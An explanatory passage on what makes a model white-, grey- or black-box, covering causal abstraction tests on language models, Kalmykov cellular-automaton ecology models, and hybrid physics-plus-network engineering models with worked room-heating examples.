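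The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and has some state that leads to each possible output. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from its pattern in a layer, look up the value that the algorithm would hold, and after a swap choose a pattern that produces the required output. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, using the network only as a code for the inputs. The theorem doesn't cover the small loan network, which gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same middle values, so no map of that layer could support the false claim about its neurons. But Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps its inputs distinct.

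In one test, they also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and have to name the recipient. Only the two larger sizes learned to do this. With a flexible non-linear map, however, the proposed algorithm matched models of every size, and it matched them perfectly when their weights were still random. An untrained model cannot carry out the algorithm in any useful sense, so a high score from such a map is not evidence about the model.

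One reply is that a map must also work on inputs that were not used to find it, as Geiger, Harding and Icard argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). This rules out maps that merely fit known cases. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this requirement when a map scored low on sentences with names that were not in its training data. On new sentences with familiar names, though, the maps did well even for random networks. The reply therefore works only if the new inputs differ enough from the old ones, and it is not obvious in advance how much is enough.

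Another option is to allow only rotations and similar linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the scores of these maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot formally justify the restriction. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), a linear map can also choose a direction halfway between a neuron that has no effect on the output and a direction that does. Swaps along the combined direction change the output, so the inert neuron appears to be part of the cause.

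Causal abstraction is still a better test than reading a list of activations, because it can prove a claim wrong. Anyone who calls a network white-box because of a good score should check what kind of map produced that score, and what score the same procedure gives on an untrained copy of the network.

### "What if" questions

The interventions so far change values inside a model or at its input. A borrower who asks "what if I had earned 5,000 more?" may be asking about a change in their life, which could affect several inputs. In the linear model, the extra income adds 10 points if everything else stays the same. But the borrower might have used the money to pay off 2,000 of debt, which would add another 6 points. Even a complete trace of the model can't show which answer is right, because the model contains nothing about how people's debts respond to their income.

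Such questions are counterfactual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual question as one that asks how an output would have differed under another intervention, given what was observed and with other external factors held fixed. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which kinds of model can be used to answer these questions. They call a class of models causally interpretable for a given question if any two models in the class that agree on all the observed data also agree on the answer.

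Hwang and colleagues give the example of a program that rates the attractiveness of faces in photographs. Suppose a hidden factor also affects the photographs and is present in exactly the people who smile. One network responds to the smile and another to the hidden factor, so they give the same rating to every photograph in the data. But if a smiling man had not smiled, the first network would have rated him lower and the second would not. They prove that models that predict directly from pixels are never causally interpretable in this sense.

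Models that predict from named features, such as gender, smiling and high cheekbones, generally do no better. In the example, smiling affects the cheekbones, which are high in 60% of smiling faces and 30% of the others. The data don't show whether a smile would have raised a particular unsmiling person's cheekbones, so two models that use cheekbones can differ on the rating.

Restricting which features the model may use solves this problem. If the model ignores cheekbones and uses only gender and smiling, the problem doesn't arise, because smiling doesn't change anyone's gender. Hwang and colleagues give a rule for finding the largest set of features that keeps a question answerable. The rule requires knowing what the feature in question affects, but not the full network of causes. The restriction makes the model less accurate because it loses features that help it predict.

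Causal interpretability in this sense is narrower than its name suggests, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the computation. A network may have it even if nobody can read how it combines the permitted features. The bank's linear model can be followed, but it lacks causal interpretability for questions about income.

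## Testing for control over local interactions

The bank's linear model leaves out how a borrower's income affects their debt. Vyacheslav and Lev Kalmykov, who work at biophysics institutes, want models to contain such interactions. They consider a model transparent to the degree that it controls the cause-effect interactions of its elements. In a model of a lawn, the elements are shoots and patches of soil, and they interact when a shoot spreads into the next patch.

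### Two conditions and a ranking

Kalmykov, Kalmykov and colleagues set two conditions for a white-box model in *Manifesto for transparent mathematical modeling*. Operational transparency means the modeller builds the system from basic elements and controls their states and relations. Semantic transparency means the modeller uses explicit concepts from a general theory of the domain. Operational transparency lets a person look up or change any site of the grass model at any step. To make the model semantically transparent, the Kalmykovs take the site's states and rules from their theory of ecosystems, in which the basic unit is one individual together with the patch of habitat that supports it.

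Semantic transparency is like Lipton's decomposability but stricter, because the meanings must come from a theory, not just be easy to state. It would have supplied some of the reasons missing from MYCIN's rules.

*A solution to the biodiversity paradox by logical deterministic cellular automata* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2014) ranks models by the type of mathematics they use. It classes differential equations, matrix models and stochastic models (those that involve chance) as black-box, on the grounds that they do not represent individuals and their local interactions. Cellular automata with chance in their rules are grey-box, and deterministic ones are white-box if their if-then rules come from axioms about the domain.

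John Conway's Game of Life shows why Kalmykov and colleagues add that proviso. It is a cellular automaton in which a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every step is visible, but the rules are not based on a theory of any real organism. Kalmykov and colleagues call the game a distant metaphor that one could class as abstract art. They wrote their own ecological program by replacing the rules in a Game of Life program.

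A neural network also seems to meet the operational condition. Anyone who has the weights can set the output of any unit and watch the effect on the units connected to it, as in the ablations of the small loan network. A computer stores each weight as one of a finite set of values, so a running network is discrete too, despite the Kalmykovs' objection that networks rely on continuous mathematics and fitted parameters. The semantic condition excludes the network, because nobody has a theory that explains what its middle units stand for or why their weights are right. Control over local interactions therefore separates white boxes from black ones less well than the Kalmykovs' definition suggests.

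### The grass model, step by step

Each site in the 2015 grass model has one of four states: free (0), occupied by a living shoot (1), regenerating (2) or boundary (3). Boundary sites never change. An occupied site always becomes regenerating at the next step. A free or regenerating site becomes occupied if a neighbour holds a living shoot, and otherwise is free.

In the hexagonal neighbourhood, every site has six neighbours. The sites around a starting shoot form rings, and the kth ring has 6k sites.

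Suppose the lattice is unbounded and holds one shoot. At step 1, the shoot dies and its offspring fill the first ring, giving 6 living shoots. At step 2, the first ring regenerates. The centre fills again because it has finished regenerating and has living neighbours, and the second ring fills for the first time, giving 1 + 12 = 13. At step 3, the centre and the second ring regenerate while the first and third rings fill, giving 6 + 18 = 24. At step 4, the living shoots are in the centre, the second ring and the fourth ring, giving 1 + 12 + 24 = 37.

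The pattern continues, with living shoots on every second ring counting inwards from the outermost. There are 1.5(t + 1)² living shoots at an odd step t, and 1.5(t + 1)² − 0.5 at an even step. A person can also work out the state of any site from its distance to the start, without running the program.

The intervention test shows that the distinction between free and regenerating sites has no causal effect in this model. Both follow the same rules, so changing a regenerating site to a free one changes nothing that happens afterwards. The whole model reduces to one rule: a site will hold a living shoot at the next step if it does not hold one now and a neighbour does. A reader of the full rules might think that untouched soil is easier to colonise than soil that has just recovered, much as a reader of a decision tree may think a redundant test mattered. The distinction would matter if recovery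 took longer than one step. The Kalmykovs have also studied that case and found that lengthening the recovery time can kill the entire population.

### Comparison with the Verhulst equation

The Verhulst equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), has the solution

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

where N₀ is the starting population. Each shoot contributes growth at the rate r(1 − N/K), which is close to r in an empty plot and falls to zero as the population approaches K. The population therefore grows fastest at K/2, which gives the curve its S shape.

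The table compares the two models over the first five steps. It also includes a calculation by Kalmykov and Kalmykov in which every shoot has six offspring and none of them compete for space. In the Verhulst column, r is the natural logarithm of 6, so that the population initially grows about sixfold per step. K is 1,250, half the sites on a 50 by 50 lattice, because each site in the grass model ends up holding a living shoot every second step.

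| Step | Grass model | Six offspring each, no competition | Verhulst equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 36 | 35 |
| 3 | 24 | 216 | 184 |
| 4 | 37 | 1,296 | 637 |
| 5 | 54 | 7,776 | 1,077 |

By step 5, the Verhulst population has nearly filled the plot, while the grass model has 54 shoots. The six shoots of step 1 could produce 36 offspring, but they can reach only 13 sites. In the Verhulst equation, growth slows only when the total population is large compared with K, so crowding around a single shoot has no effect. A smaller r would bring the ends of the curves closer together but would not make their beginnings match, because the Verhulst population at first multiplies by a constant factor, while the grass spreads at its edges.

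The automaton has the advantage of explaining the S-curve. A patch spreads outwards until it runs out of room, and someone can check this site by site. That doesn't show whether actual grass grows this way. Kalmykov and Kalmykov write that their main goal was to demonstrate the method, not to imitate lawn grasses.

### Lattice sizes and boundaries

They ran the model on lattices of 3 by 3, 8 by 8, 23 by 23 and 98 by 98 sites, with 100 starting positions in each experiment. Some lattices had a boundary, while others formed a torus, on which a shoot that spreads past the right-hand edge reappears on the left. They also tried a "tripod" neighbourhood that allows each shoot only three offspring. The starting position affected the population curve on lattices with a boundary but not on a torus, where every site has the same surroundings.

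They examined the curves more closely on a 50 by 50 lattice. With six offspring per shoot, the population on the torus levelled off at step 32. On the bounded lattice, growth slowed sharply at step 25, when the grass reached the edge, and stopped at step 49. These times roughly match the distances the grass had to spread. No site on the torus is more than 33 steps from the start, whereas grass that starts in the middle of a bounded lattice needs about 25 steps to reach the nearest edge and about 50 to reach the farthest corners.

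With three offspring per shoot, the population on the torus followed a double S-curve. It rose, paused for five steps, started to grow again at step 53 and levelled off at step 98. Shoots that spread in only three directions leave gaps. After the grass has gone all the way round the torus, it meets its own earlier growth out of phase and fills those gaps, which causes the second rise. With a boundary, the grass cannot wrap around, and the population stopped growing at step 72, reaching at most 834 shoots, or about a third of the sites.

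This mechanism would be hard to guess from the double curve alone, and someone could easily fit an equation to the curve without discovering it. Here the Kalmykovs' approach works as they intended.

Their criterion also does not depend on size. A site on the 98 by 98 lattice follows the same rules and has the same number of neighbours as a site on a small one, so a white-box automaton stays white-box however large it grows, even when its simple rules produce global behaviour that nobody can predict.

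### Competition between species

The Kalmykovs' most ambitious claims concern the competitive exclusion principle. Under this principle, as stated in *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, a review by other researchers, two species competing for a single resource cannot coexist at a steady state. Yet thousands of similar species share rainforests and oceans, a puzzle ecologists call the biodiversity paradox.

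To study competitive exclusion, the Kalmykovs added a second species to the grass model. The two species differ only in that the stronger one always takes a site both could spread into. A row of three sites is enough to show exclusion. If the stronger species starts at the left end and the weaker at the right, both can spread into the middle site, and the stronger takes it. One step later, the stronger species spreads from there to both ends, and the weaker species is extinct.

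A row of four sites gives a different result. At the first step, the stronger species spreads to the second site and the weaker to the third. At the next step, those two sites regenerate while each species returns to its own end. The two patterns alternate forever. Neither species can cross the middle, because the second and third sites are always occupied together and regenerate together. But if we remove the weaker species' shoot from the third site just once, the stronger species takes over the row.

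In a larger experiment, Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2012, *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle*) placed single shoots of two, three or four species at random on a torus of 26 by 26 sites. Each shoot could spread to six sites, each two places away in a straight line. Across 100 series of 200 runs, all species survived in 75.0% of the two-species runs, 38.4% of the three-species runs and 9.2% of the four-species runs. On lattices with an odd number of sites per side, such as 27 or 101, the stronger of two species always eliminated the weaker.

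They attribute the survivals to gaps in the advancing waves of shoots that let another species through. They conclude that the known formulations of the principle are wrong and propose a stricter one, in which exclusion follows only if every individual of the weaker species meets and loses to an individual of the strongest species every time it tries to use a limiting resource.

The neighbourhood rule suggests a simpler explanation. Every offspring lands zero or two rows and zero or two columns from its parent. If we number the rows and columns, a shoot in an even row and an odd column therefore has descendants only in even rows and odd columns. On a torus with an even number of sites per side, this divides the lattice into four sets of sites, and shoots in different sets can never affect each other. With an odd number of sites per side, a line of descent that goes round the torus can pass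 from even columns to odd ones, so the sets are no longer separate.

If species coexist when they start in different sets, two randomly placed species should coexist in about 3/4 (75%) of runs, three in 3/4 × 2/4 (37.5%), and four in 3/4 × 2/4 × 1/4 (9.4%). These figures are very close to the experimental results.

No site was ever open to more than one of the surviving species, so they were not really competing for a single resource. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the exclusion principle as the review states it. It is better evidence for white-box modelling, because anyone with the rules can find this separation between the species and check it by arithmetic. It also shows that people can see every event in a model and still misinterpret the result.

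Kalmykov and Kalmykov later acknowledged that coexistence in their deterministic models depended on moderate reproduction or particular starting positions. *Axiomatic-deductive theory of competition of complete competitors* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2020) removed these restrictions and let chance decide contests for a site, with odds that favoured the stronger species. The species then coexisted wherever they started, with differences in competitiveness of up to 31% when each began with one shoot and up to 22% when half the territory was occupied at the start. This result is more convincing, but by the Kalmykovs' own ranking it comes from a grey-box model.

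Pásztor and colleagues criticised another ecologist's model of coexistence, arguing that a mechanism is not robust if it works only for finely tuned values. Kalmykov and Kalmykov reply in the 2020 paper that every mechanism operates under certain conditions and is reliable under them. That is a fair defence of studying special cases, but explaining why a rainforest has so many species also requires evidence that rainforests meet those conditions.

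### Explicit rules that involve chance

Kalmykov and Kalmykov call the 2020 model completely white-box if the stronger species wins every contest, and grey-box if it wins most of them. The two versions have the same sites, neighbours and rules, except for the number that sets how often the stronger species wins.

A rule can involve chance and still be easy to read. *Easy, fast and reproducible Stochastic Cellular Automata with chouca* (Génin, Dupont and colleagues, 2024) presents software for models with such rules and illustrates it with a mussel bed on wave-exposed rocks. An empty cell fills with mussels with probability αq, where q is the share of its four neighbours that hold mussels. If α is 1 and two neighbours hold mussels, the probability is 0.5. Waves dislodge the mussels in a cell with a baseline probability (0.2 in the example), or a higher one if a neighbouring cell is already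 disturbed. A disturbed cell always becomes empty at the next step. These rules are no harder to understand than those of the grass model. Génin and colleagues list applications of similar automata to forests, coral reefs, epidemics and tumours.

One can also trace a single run completely by recording the computer's random numbers. Each draw counts as a causal step, because changing it can change whether the mussels stay. But the draw has no meaning in mussel biology. It stands in for everything about the waves that the model omits, so it makes some sense to call the model grey-box as an account of the mechanism, although as a computation it is as white-box as the grass model.

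Removing chance can also make a model worse. In nature, the stronger species presumably loses some contests, so a rule under which it always wins is more definite but no more accurate. If the modeller doesn't know what decides a contest, a probability at least allows for either outcome.

### Equations derived from physical law

Engineers put models of circuits and mechanical systems at the white-box end of their scale, but these models usually consist of differential equations, which the Kalmykovs rank at the black-box end.

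Take a row of equal weights joined by springs, with xᵢ as the displacement of the ith weight from its resting place, m as its mass and k as the stiffness of each spring:

m d²xᵢ/dt² = k(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) − k(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

Every weight is a separate element, and only its two neighbours act on it. A person can move one weight in the model and follow the effect along the row. The rule comes from Newton's and Hooke's laws, which are a well-established domain theory. The model meets both of the Kalmykovs' conditions, even though their ranking would make it a black box. The Verhulst equation fails the conditions mainly because it has no individuals in it, rather than because it is a differential equation.

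Kalmykov and colleagues prefer discrete models partly because the world consists of discrete systems and automata avoid rounding errors. Rounding can make a simulation less accurate, but it doesn't make the row of weights harder to follow. They also accept that black-box models can be useful in engineering, but insist that science needs mechanisms. That distinction doesn't help with the weights and springs, because the engineer's equation already describes the mechanism. It seems better to keep the two conditions and drop the ranking by type of mathematics.

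Other ecologists use "mechanistic" more loosely than the Kalmykovs do. *Intraspecific predator interference promotes biodiversity in ecosystems* presents a mechanistic model in which many consumer species live on one or a few resources because members of the same species interfere with each other. The species also coexist in simulations that follow individuals and include chance. Here, "mechanistic" means that the model includes a process that could produce the result, whether or not its rules are deterministic.

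### The need for a theory in advance

PeerJ published the one full peer review of the grass paper in its *Review History*. The reviewer found the modelling interesting and already accepted the value of white boxes, but could not recommend the first version. The reviewer warned that if the mechanism is unknown, as it often is, "white models risk becoming computer games without relevance for the real problem". The reviewer also did not understand the statement that the model performs "hyper-logical automatic deductive inference". A second reader, who never sent a full review, asked what concrete results had emerged. The editor requested major revisions in February 2015 and accepted the new version in April.

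Kalmykov and Kalmykov concede much of the first point in the published paper. They write that rules with no basis in the first principles of the subject may have little relevance to the real problem, and that finding adequate axioms is the main difficulty of their method. They had said much the same in 2014. Their solution is to start from a good theory, which is sensible where one exists. But ecologists often build models because they do not yet know how a system works, and the method gives them no way to find out which axioms are right. To do that, they would have to compare the model's predictions with observations, as with any other model.

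"Hyper-logical" seems to mean that the program applies the same if-then rules to every site at once, and that the local changes add up to a change in the whole lattice. The program does this, but so does the Game of Life, so this is not evidence that the rules describe grass correctly.

### Explicitly explainable AI

In their 2024 paper on AI, Kalmykov and Kalmykov propose to apply the method beyond ecology. They argue that attempts to explain neural networks have not opened the black box, and that researchers should instead pair each network with a transparent symbolic AI, a program that applies logical rules to explicit concepts. This program would be a deterministic cellular automaton that checks the reliability, safety and ethics of the network's decisions during and after training. They call this approach "explicitly explainable AI".

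According to the paper, four obstacles have held symbolic AI back since the 1970s. Most mathematical methods do not control local interactions, the terms of natural language are vague, there is no shared account of what kinds of things the world contains, and the number of options to search quickly becomes unmanageable. The Kalmykovs propose using automata to control local interactions, theories that define every term, and Vyacheslav Kalmykov's general theory of life as the shared account. They think the search problem disappears because an automaton combines local decisions directly into a global one, in time proportional to the size of the system and the length of its rules.

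The paper states that its analysis "fully confirmed" the hypothesis. Its working examples are the models of population growth and competition. It does not connect an automaton to a neural network or report a case where an automaton caught a network's error. Its research programme still includes finding a universal ontology and an ethical goal common to all humans and all forms of AI.

In the lending example, to check a network's decision to refuse a loan, the automaton would need rules derived from a theory of who repays. A bank with a theory good enough to check every decision could use it to make the decisions, without the network. A partial check is more realistic, such as a program that rejects any decision in which an extra missed payment improved the applicant's score. This would be easy to follow and might catch serious errors, but it wouldn't make the network any more readable, and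 it doesn't require a cellular automaton.

The answer to the fourth obstacle is also unconvincing. The grass model runs quickly because it only computes the next state from the current one, whereas symbolic AI ran into trouble when a program had to choose among many possible sequences of actions. Kalmykov and Kalmykov themselves count chess as a kind of cellular automaton, since its pieces move on a grid by explicit local rules. A computer can apply those rules to a position almost instantly, but choosing a good move requires comparing an enormous number of possible continuations.

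## Placing mixed models in the grey range

The Kalmykovs propose pairing an automaton with a neural network, which would make a mixed model because a person could follow only one of the two parts. Engineers have built mixed models for decades, usually because they know only some of the equations that govern a process. "Grey-box" most often refers to such models, although some people also apply it to models that aren't mixed, as the Kalmykovs do with explicit rules that involve chance.

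### One room, four models

Suppose a heating engineer wants to predict the temperature of a room. A simple equation for this is

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

where T is the indoor temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature and Q is the heater's power in kilowatts. R is the thermal resistance, or how many degrees of difference between indoors and outdoors it takes to drive out one kilowatt of heat. C is the thermal capacity, the energy needed to warm the room by one degree. The letters come from an analogy with electrical circuits. In *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026), capacitors represent the rooms and walls of a building, and resistors represent things that impede heat, such as insulation.

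If the engineer calculates both numbers from the building's plans, the model is a white box. Suppose the room loses 40 watts per degree through the walls, 30 through the windows and 30 through draughts. That is a total of 0.1 kW per degree, so R is 10. Suppose the materials give a C of 2 kWh per degree. At 20 °C inside and 5 °C outside, the room loses 1.5 kW, so a 1.5 kW heater should keep it at 20 °C.

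Suppose the engineer finds on a cloudy evening that the room actually needs 1.875 kW to stay at 20 °C. R must then be 15/1.875 = 8. When the engineer turns the heater off, the room starts to cool at 0.75 °C an hour, so C is 1.875/0.75 = 2.5. In practice, a program would choose the values of R and C that best match a long record. For example, *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) fitted a similar equation to three months of room temperatures generated by a more detailed building model. Researchers in this field call the result a grey-box model.

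A record of one unheated night would not have been enough to tell the two pairs of values apart. With the heater off, the temperature depends on R and C only through their product, which is 20 hours for both pairs, so both models predict that the room will cool from 20 °C to 14.1 °C in ten hours. Their predictions differ only once the heater is on.

The equation also leaves out sunshine. Suppose that on a sunny afternoon, with the heater at 1.5 kW and the same temperatures as before, the room warms by 0.25 °C an hour, while the fitted equation predicts cooling of 0.15 °C an hour. The engineer could add a neural network that estimates the missing heat from the two temperatures, the heater power, the time of day and the cloud cover. The network would have to output 1 kW to match the measurement. Or the engineer could drop the equation and train the network to predict the change in temperature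 directly. With these five inputs and two middle layers of 32 units, the network has 1,281 parameters.

| Model | Parameters fitted to data | Predicted change on the sunny afternoon (measured: +0.25 °C an hour) | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation, R and C from the plans | 0 | 0.00 | White |
| Equation, R and C fitted | 2 | −0.15 | Grey |
| Fitted equation plus network | 1,283 | +0.25 | Darker grey |
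| Network alone | 1,281 | +0.25 | Black |

The first model comes closer than the second only because it underestimates the heat loss, which partly makes up for the missing sunshine.

The step from white to grey changes only where the numbers come from. The equation is as easy to follow with an R of 8 as with an R of 10, because the arithmetic is the same. The network makes the computation hard to follow, and the engineer may not need it. The equation in *Reducing Building Heat Demand* accounts for sunshine with a simple, readable term, which multiplies the measured solar radiation by a fitted constant. If the radiation is 0.5 kW per square metre and the constant is 2 square metres, this term supplies the missing kilowatt.

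A grey-box model also isn't guaranteed to work in new conditions. *Comparing Building Thermal Dynamics Models and Estimation Methods for Grid-Edge Applications* (2025) tested circuit models like this one, along with regression models, and found all of them performed poorly when the heating was controlled in arbitrary ways.

### Parallel, series and ensemble models

The room equation with an added network is a parallel model, in which the two parts run side by side and the program adds their results. Vehicle models can have the same structure. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) models one vehicle with tyre and drivetrain formulas, with a neural network, and with the sum of the two. The paper calls only the sum "gray-box", but the formulas alone contain 16 unknown parameters, so a building researcher would probably call them grey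 as well.

In a series model, one part feeds the other. *Grey Box Modelling* (Sohlberg and Jacobsen, 2008) describes a steel mill that passes steel strip through tanks of hydrochloric acid to remove oxide. The conservation of mass determines how the liquids flow and mix, but nobody had an equation for how fast the oxide uses up the acid, so the modellers fitted a general formula for that rate and put it inside the known equations. In simulations, the mill could raise production by about 15% while keeping the acid within acceptable limits.

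The order of the parts matters because, as *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (2025) points out, a learned part can override physics that comes before it but can't bypass physics that comes after it. Suppose a network estimates R from how far the windows are open and passes it to the room equation. As long as R is positive, an unheated room can't warm up when it is colder outside, however inaccurate the estimate. If a network instead takes the equation's predicted temperature as input, it can learn to disregard that prediction.

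The opaque part may also run before the model makes any predictions. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate R and C. A reader can then follow the room equation with those values, but not how the network estimated them.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several complete models. Yue's definition classes an ensemble of a neural network and a linear regression as grey-box, which seems too broad. Suppose a bank averages the two models' estimates of the chance that an applicant will repay, and lends if the average is at least 50%. For one applicant, the linear model gives 60% and the network 30%, so the average is 45% and the bank refuses. The bank can show the applicant how the linear model reached 60%, which is above the threshold, but not how the network reached the 30% that led to the refusal.

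### Greybox XAI

*Greybox XAI*, a 2022 system for classifying photographs, puts an opaque component before a readable one. Its main test was to recognise a building's architectural style from its facade. The dataset has about 1,500 photographs, four styles and 15 kinds of architectural part, such as pointed arches and portholes.

First, a deep neural network labels each pixel with the part it belongs to, or as background. The program reduces this map to a list of which parts are present. A logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, then adds up the weights of those parts for each style and picks the style with the highest total. If the only parts present are a rounded arch, a lintelled doorway and a porthole, Baroque scores 0.13 + 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.30 and Renaissance scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. The system answers "Baroque", and the user can see why. The user can also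 see that the answer is shaky, because art historians associate all three parts with both styles.

The first network remains opaque. Bennetot and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't explain why it detected a given part. When the network detected parts that weren't there, the logistic regression predicted the wrong style and gave an invalid explanation.

The complete system classified 94.04% of the buildings correctly, compared with 95.69% to 96.48% for three standard opaque networks. Given the correct list of parts, the logistic regression alone reached 97.65%, so most of the system's errors seem to come from the opaque component that identifies the parts. Bennetot and colleagues also found that the regression's links between parts and styles exactly matched those drawn up by art historians, which is reassuring about the regression but isn't evidence about the opaque component.

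The label "grey" is fair here if it comes with a description of the two components. A user can dispute the step from "pointed arch" to "Gothic", and can check the photograph for a pointed arch. This works less well if the user can't check the parts by eye. Concept modules, which make a language model express its predictions partly through named concepts, have the same problem.

### When the readable part does little of the work

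In a parallel model, the readable part can become almost irrelevant without any loss of accuracy. Suppose training sets R in the room equation to 80 instead of 8, so the equation gives a heat loss of 0.19 kW instead of 1.875 kW. The network also receives both temperatures, so it can learn to subtract the missing 1.69 kW. The combined model then makes the same predictions as before. It still contains a textbook equation, but anyone who reads R will wrongly conclude that the room is very well insulated.

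The engineer can detect this with an ablation. On a cloudy night, with the heater at 1.5 kW and the usual temperatures, the room cools by 0.15 °C an hour. If R is 8, the network contributes nothing, and setting its output to zero leaves the prediction unchanged. If R is 80, setting the output to zero changes the prediction to a rise of 0.53 °C an hour, which shows that the network was modelling most of the heat loss through the walls.

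A second check is to repeat the training from different starting values. If R comes out as 8 in one run and 80 in another, with equally good predictions, the data and the training method don't determine R, so it shouldn't be read as a property of the room. Comparing the mixed model with a network alone is less informative. If the two are equally accurate, the equation hasn't improved the predictions, but it may still be producing most of them.

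Modellers try to prevent the problem by penalising the network for contributing too much. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), one method keeps the network's contribution as small as possible, which suits models that add the two parts together. Another penalises the difference between the full model and a version with only the scientific part. This works for more kinds of model, but modellers have to design the reduced version for each. In simulations, *Hybrid Neural Network Augmented Physics-based Models for Nonlinear Filtering* (2022) got better results with a limit on the network's contribution than without one.

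Too strong a penalty causes the opposite error. If the engineer only has data from sunny afternoons and the network can barely contribute, the equation has to account for the sun's heat. The room then appears to need only 0.875 kW to stay at 20 °C, which gives an R of about 17, more than twice the true value. *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* (2022) therefore recommends testing the effect of the penalties empirically and proposes a way to do so after training. For a single room, the simplest safeguard is probably to measure R separately on a cloudy night.

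### Finer shades of grey

In *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification*, the Swedish control engineer Lennart Ljung (2007) divides the grey range by how much physical insight a model uses. Light grey models, like the fitted room equation, come from careful physical modelling, and only some of their constants are unknown. Dark grey models take less effort. For example, the power an immersion heater delivers to water is proportional to the square of its voltage, so a straight-line model can predict the water's temperature from the squared voltage but not from the voltage itself. Ljung's rule is that this kind of modelling should need only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes.

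Ljung and Johan Schoukens later extended the scale to seven shades in *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019).

| Shade | How the modeller builds the model |
|---|---|
| Snow-white | From physical laws, with every constant known |
| Off-white | From physical laws, with some constants fitted |
| Smoke-grey | From rough physical reasoning, such as squaring the voltage |
| Steel-grey | From linear models that each hold near one operating condition |
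| Slate-grey | From standard blocks that may or may not match physical parts |
| Black | From a flexible formula, such as a neural network |
| Pit-black | From the raw data, for example by copying the most similar past case |

Like Karplus's spectrum, this scale describes how a model is built, not how easy it is to read. Copying the most similar past case is the darkest method on the scale, yet Bennetot and colleagues list a version of it among the transparent ones. A person can look at the past case and judge whether it is similar. The room equation with an added network doesn't fit any single shade, because the equation is off-white and the network is black.

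Torsten Bohlin, another Swedish control engineer, was more concerned with how to combine prior knowledge with measurements. His *Practical Grey-box Process Identification* (2006) supplies software for the task and applies it to cases from the paper and steel industries. Sohlberg and Jacobsen cite an earlier guide by Bohlin to developing grey-box models in repeated rounds. They summarise the idea behind grey-box modelling as "don't estimate what you already know", but test that knowledge against data. They developed their acid model in such rounds, starting with a constant rate of acid use. They then tried adding one term at a time, such as one for the speed of the strip, and kept the term that reduced the error most if the improvement was statistically significant.

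This keeps the fitted part small enough to learn from. In the next stage of the same production line, rubber rollers squeeze the acid off the strip. Modelling this stage showed that it also depended on the strip's thickness, which nobody had known. Operators can use the fitted flow past each pair of rollers to identify which ones are worn out.

Boos, Mälzer and colleagues argued in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (2025) that the old categories had become ambiguous. Engineers traditionally chose the label by whether a model came from prior knowledge or from data, but the spread of machine learning had shifted attention to whether people could understand the model. This is much the same split that led Velten and Yue to label linear regression differently. "Grey-box" had also come to cover many kinds of hybrid.

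Their solution is a map with two axes, one for how far a model depends on knowledge or on fitting to data, and the other for its complexity. Simple models based on knowledge, such as Hooke's law, are white, and complex fitted ones, such as deep neural networks, are black. Complex models based on knowledge are "human-grey". An example is the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces and solves physical equations for each. Simple fitted models, such as decision trees, are "data-grey".

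The map separates two properties that a single scale conflates, and it makes linear regression data-grey. But Boos and colleagues also use the first axis to represent interpretability, which brings back some of the confusion. They place decision trees at the fitted end of that axis while describing them as comprehensible. Their terms also work best for models of a single kind. Decision trees and finite element models are both grey although neither is mixed, while the room equation with an added network has one part near the white corner and another near the black one.

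### One label, a scale or a profile

Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, object that the choice between white, grey and black is sometimes subjective. They add that any white-box model can become grey or black depending on the situation and, like Lipton, mention linear models with many inputs. The room equation could change in the same way if an engineer wrote one for each of 200 rooms and connected neighbouring rooms with further resistances. Every number would still have a plain meaning, but nobody could work out by hand how opening a window on the ground floor would affect the attic.

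Even after assessors agree on a criterion, a reader and a time limit, they still have to decide how much opacity makes a white box grey, and a single label doesn't show what they decided. A position on a scale is more precise, but it averages the parts of a mixed model. A model that is half white and half black might therefore get the same middle score as a different kind of model that is moderately hard to read throughout.

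A profile avoids this by describing each component separately. The profile below covers the room equation with R at 8 and its added network, as well as *Greybox XAI*. It uses the earlier assumption that a person needs ten seconds to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total.

| Component | Source of its numbers | Do they have a stated meaning? | Can a person work through it? | What happens without it? |
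|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room equation | Physical law, with R and C fitted | Yes | Yes, in under a minute | The model no longer represents heat loss or the heater |
| Added network | Fitted | Only the output, in kilowatts | Only in more than three hours | No change on a cloudy night, an error of 0.4 °C an hour on the sunny afternoon |
| *Greybox XAI*: part detector | Fitted | Only the output, a map of named parts | No | The classifier has no parts to work with |
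| *Greybox XAI*: style classifier | Fitted | Yes | Yes, it has 15 weights per style | The user gets a map of parts but no style |

The last column is the most important for catching a misleading label. If R were 80, every other entry for the room model could stay the same, but removing the network would make the prediction badly wrong even on a cloudy night. A similar column for the bank's ensemble would show that removing the network reverses the refusal, while removing the linear model does not.

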